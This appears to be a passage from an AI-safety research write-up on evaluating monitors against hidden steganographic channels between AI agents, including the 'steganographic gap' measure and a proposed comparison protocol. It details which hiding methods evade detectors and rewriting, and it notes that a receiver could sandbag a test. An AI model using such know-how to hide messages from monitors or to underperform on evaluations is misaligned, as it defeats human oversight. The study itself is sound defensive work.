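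A search could instead select whole exchanges. The researcher would let many pairs of agents interact under a monitor, keep the pairs whose messages convey the hidden information and pass the monitor, and use the records of their exchanges as test material. This would copy both causes, but scoring each candidate would require a full series of interactions instead of a batch of messages.

Hand-designed schemes match neither cause, since a person thought of them. They are a much better match for the case where an agent with tools looks up a published scheme and builds it, and published schemes are the most faithful stand-ins available for that case. The argument for using them is stronger because two agents that can't confer are more likely to converge on a well-known scheme than on one found by somebody's search.

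All these examples come from the laboratory, so nobody knows which origin will be most common. But operators can check whether their monitor's verdicts affect the AI system through training, the choice between models or rejected messages. If they do, a search against that monitor reproduces part of what causes hidden channels to form. If the monitor only writes to a log that never affects the system, the search needs a different justification.

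### Matching the pattern of misses

A single monitor can do well on one kind of channel and badly on another. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) studied a defense that rewrites suspicious text. When the defense rewrote every text, the receiver could not fully recover 103 of 104 messages hidden in the choice of synonyms. When it rewrote only texts flagged by a detector, with the threshold set to limit false alarms, it stopped only one message, evidently because the detector missed nearly all of them.

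A more sensitive threshold gave better protection, but the system then altered 35 of 104 clean texts. Dimgba and Williams describe the detection as uneven across channels. An attacker who could switch between two kinds of channel got more bits through, though the gain was small enough to be chance.

A stand-in can mislead even if its average miss rate is right. This invented example gives the miss rates, in percent, of four monitors on three kinds of message. The search targeted monitor A.

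| Monitor | Hand-designed | Optimized against A | AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30 | 85 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| C | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| D | 55 | 60 | 80 |

The average miss rate is 57.5 percent on the optimized messages, close to the 56.25 percent on the AI-made ones. But A is the worst monitor on the optimized messages, when it is second best on the AI-made ones. The hand-designed messages give the correct ranking of all four monitors but understate the miss rates by 21 percentage points on average. The optimized set is therefore better here for estimating how many messages would get through. For choosing between monitors, it is better to use the hand-designed set or leave A out of the comparison.

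A monitor can also miss optimized and AI-made messages at the same rate for different reasons. A researcher could check this by retraining the monitor on optimized messages and testing whether it then catches more of the AI-made ones. If it does, the two kinds share features that the monitor can learn. Retraining may not help, though. Shi and colleagues found, working with images, that training a detector on optimized messages can make it worse at catching others.

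Another check is to alter both kinds of text in the same way and see when the hidden information disappears. Researchers may not know the code used in AI-made messages, so they need a way to measure the hidden information without it.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues' comparison between a receiver and a trusted sentinel provides such a measure, which they call the steganographic gap. The researcher picks a task with answers that can be scored, and both systems attempt it with and without the text. Then

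gap = (R₁ − R₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

where R₁ and R₀ are the best average scores that the receiver can reach with and without the text, and S₁ and S₀ are the same for the sentinel. If the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. Dividing it by R₁ − R₀ gives a normalized gap, which is the share of the text's usefulness to the receiver that the sentinel cannot get.

Subtracting R₀ and S₀ matters because the two systems may have different baselines. In the experiment on the tone of loan summaries, both systems made the right decision 88 percent of the time when they had the summary. The summary raised the receiver's accuracy by about 11 points and the sentinel's by about 22, so the gap was about −11 points. The tone was informative, but it didn't help the receiver more than the sentinel.

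To test the measure on channels known to work, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries. In their invented data, nationality determined every decision, and the financial details alone predicted decisions with only about 70 percent accuracy. They built six channels, two each in the formatting, wording and meaning of the summary. The receiver was always right on all six. The sentinel had learned the same task from 1,500 ordinary summaries. The last column gives the gap after a model was given another prompt, to rewrite the summaries aggressively.

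| Where the information is | Sentinel's accuracy | Gap in points | Gap after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formatting, channel 1 | 48% | 52 | 13 |
| Formatting, channel 2 | 66% | 34 | 8 |
| Wording, channel 1 | 73% | 28 | −32 |
| Wording, channel 2 | 74% | 27 | −21 |
| Meaning, channel 1 | 52% | 48 | 42 |
| Meaning, channel 2 | 72% | 28 | 30 |

The gaps range from 27 to 52 points, so the measure detected every channel. But their size mostly reflects the task, because a receiver that scores 100 percent and a sentinel that scores 70 are 30 points apart whatever the channel is. The largest gap, 52 points, came partly from the unfamiliar style of the summaries, and correcting for that reduces it to about 35 points. In the channel with the second-largest gap, 48 points, some summaries also raised invented concerns that misled the sentinel, but the receiver had learned to ignore them.

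The gap therefore measures how much a channel helps the receiver, not how easily a monitor overlooks it, so two channels with the same gap can have very different miss rates.

Rewriting separates the channels much better. It removed most of the gap for formatting but left the gap for meaning nearly intact, since a rewrite that preserves a text's meaning also preserves anything hidden in that meaning. For wording, the receiver did worse than the sentinel, probably because it still relied on a signal that the rewriting had scrambled. The rewriting also damaged the facts in about 16 percent of the summaries the researchers sampled. Both systems read the same damaged text, so the damage affects the gap less than it affects the receiver's accuracy.

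The result also depends on the sentinel. In a coin-tracking task, the receiver had learned to reason with four code words. The normalized gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had learned none of them and 0.29 when it had learned two. Giving a sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap further. A weak sentinel can produce a gap even when nobody has hidden anything, because it understands less of the text.

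### A direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested optimized messages and messages from AI-formed channels on the same monitors. The closest is the prompting study by Schulz and colleagues, in which one monitor rated schemes the researchers supplied and schemes the models designed. Neither kind of scheme came from a search loop, and results from a single monitor can't show a pattern of misses across monitors.

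The steganographic gap would make a direct comparison possible:

1. Collect messages from agents that formed a channel without a supplied scheme, and save the receiver together with its history.
2. Run a search against one monitor to produce optimized messages of similar length and payload, on the same kind of cover.
3. Measure the gap for both sets, with the same task and the same sentinel, and keep sets in which the gaps are similar.
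4. Test both sets, along with clean covers, on several monitors that played no part in the search or in forming the channel.
5. Rewrite both sets in the same way, and compare how the gaps and the miss rates change.

The gap is evidence that the AI-made messages carry information, even if nobody can decode them. A copy of the receiver without the shared history would be a natural sentinel, because it has the same abilities. Matching the gaps then ensures that the channels being compared are about equally useful.

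The rewriting step can help explain why monitors miss messages. Suppose that monitors miss 60 percent of both sets, but rewriting closes the gap for the optimized messages and leaves it at 30 points for the AI-made ones. The optimized messages then probably hide their information in wording or formatting, while the AI-made ones hide it in meaning. In that case, training a monitor on the optimized messages might not help it detect the AI channel at all.

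The comparison could be misleading for several reasons. The task has to depend on the hidden information, or the gap will be near zero even for a working channel. A receiver that recognized the test could deliberately do badly so that its messages seemed to carry no hidden information, or it might wait until after the test to act on what it had learned. Anwar and colleagues also warn that their six channels came from training on explicit examples, and that channels that emerge on their own may be noisier and easier to disrupt. A noisy channel has a smaller gap, so a researcher would need more messages to measure it. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, the standard error with 1,000 summaries per channel was 1 to 2 points, which is small relative to a gap of 30 points but would make a gap of 3 points hard to measure.
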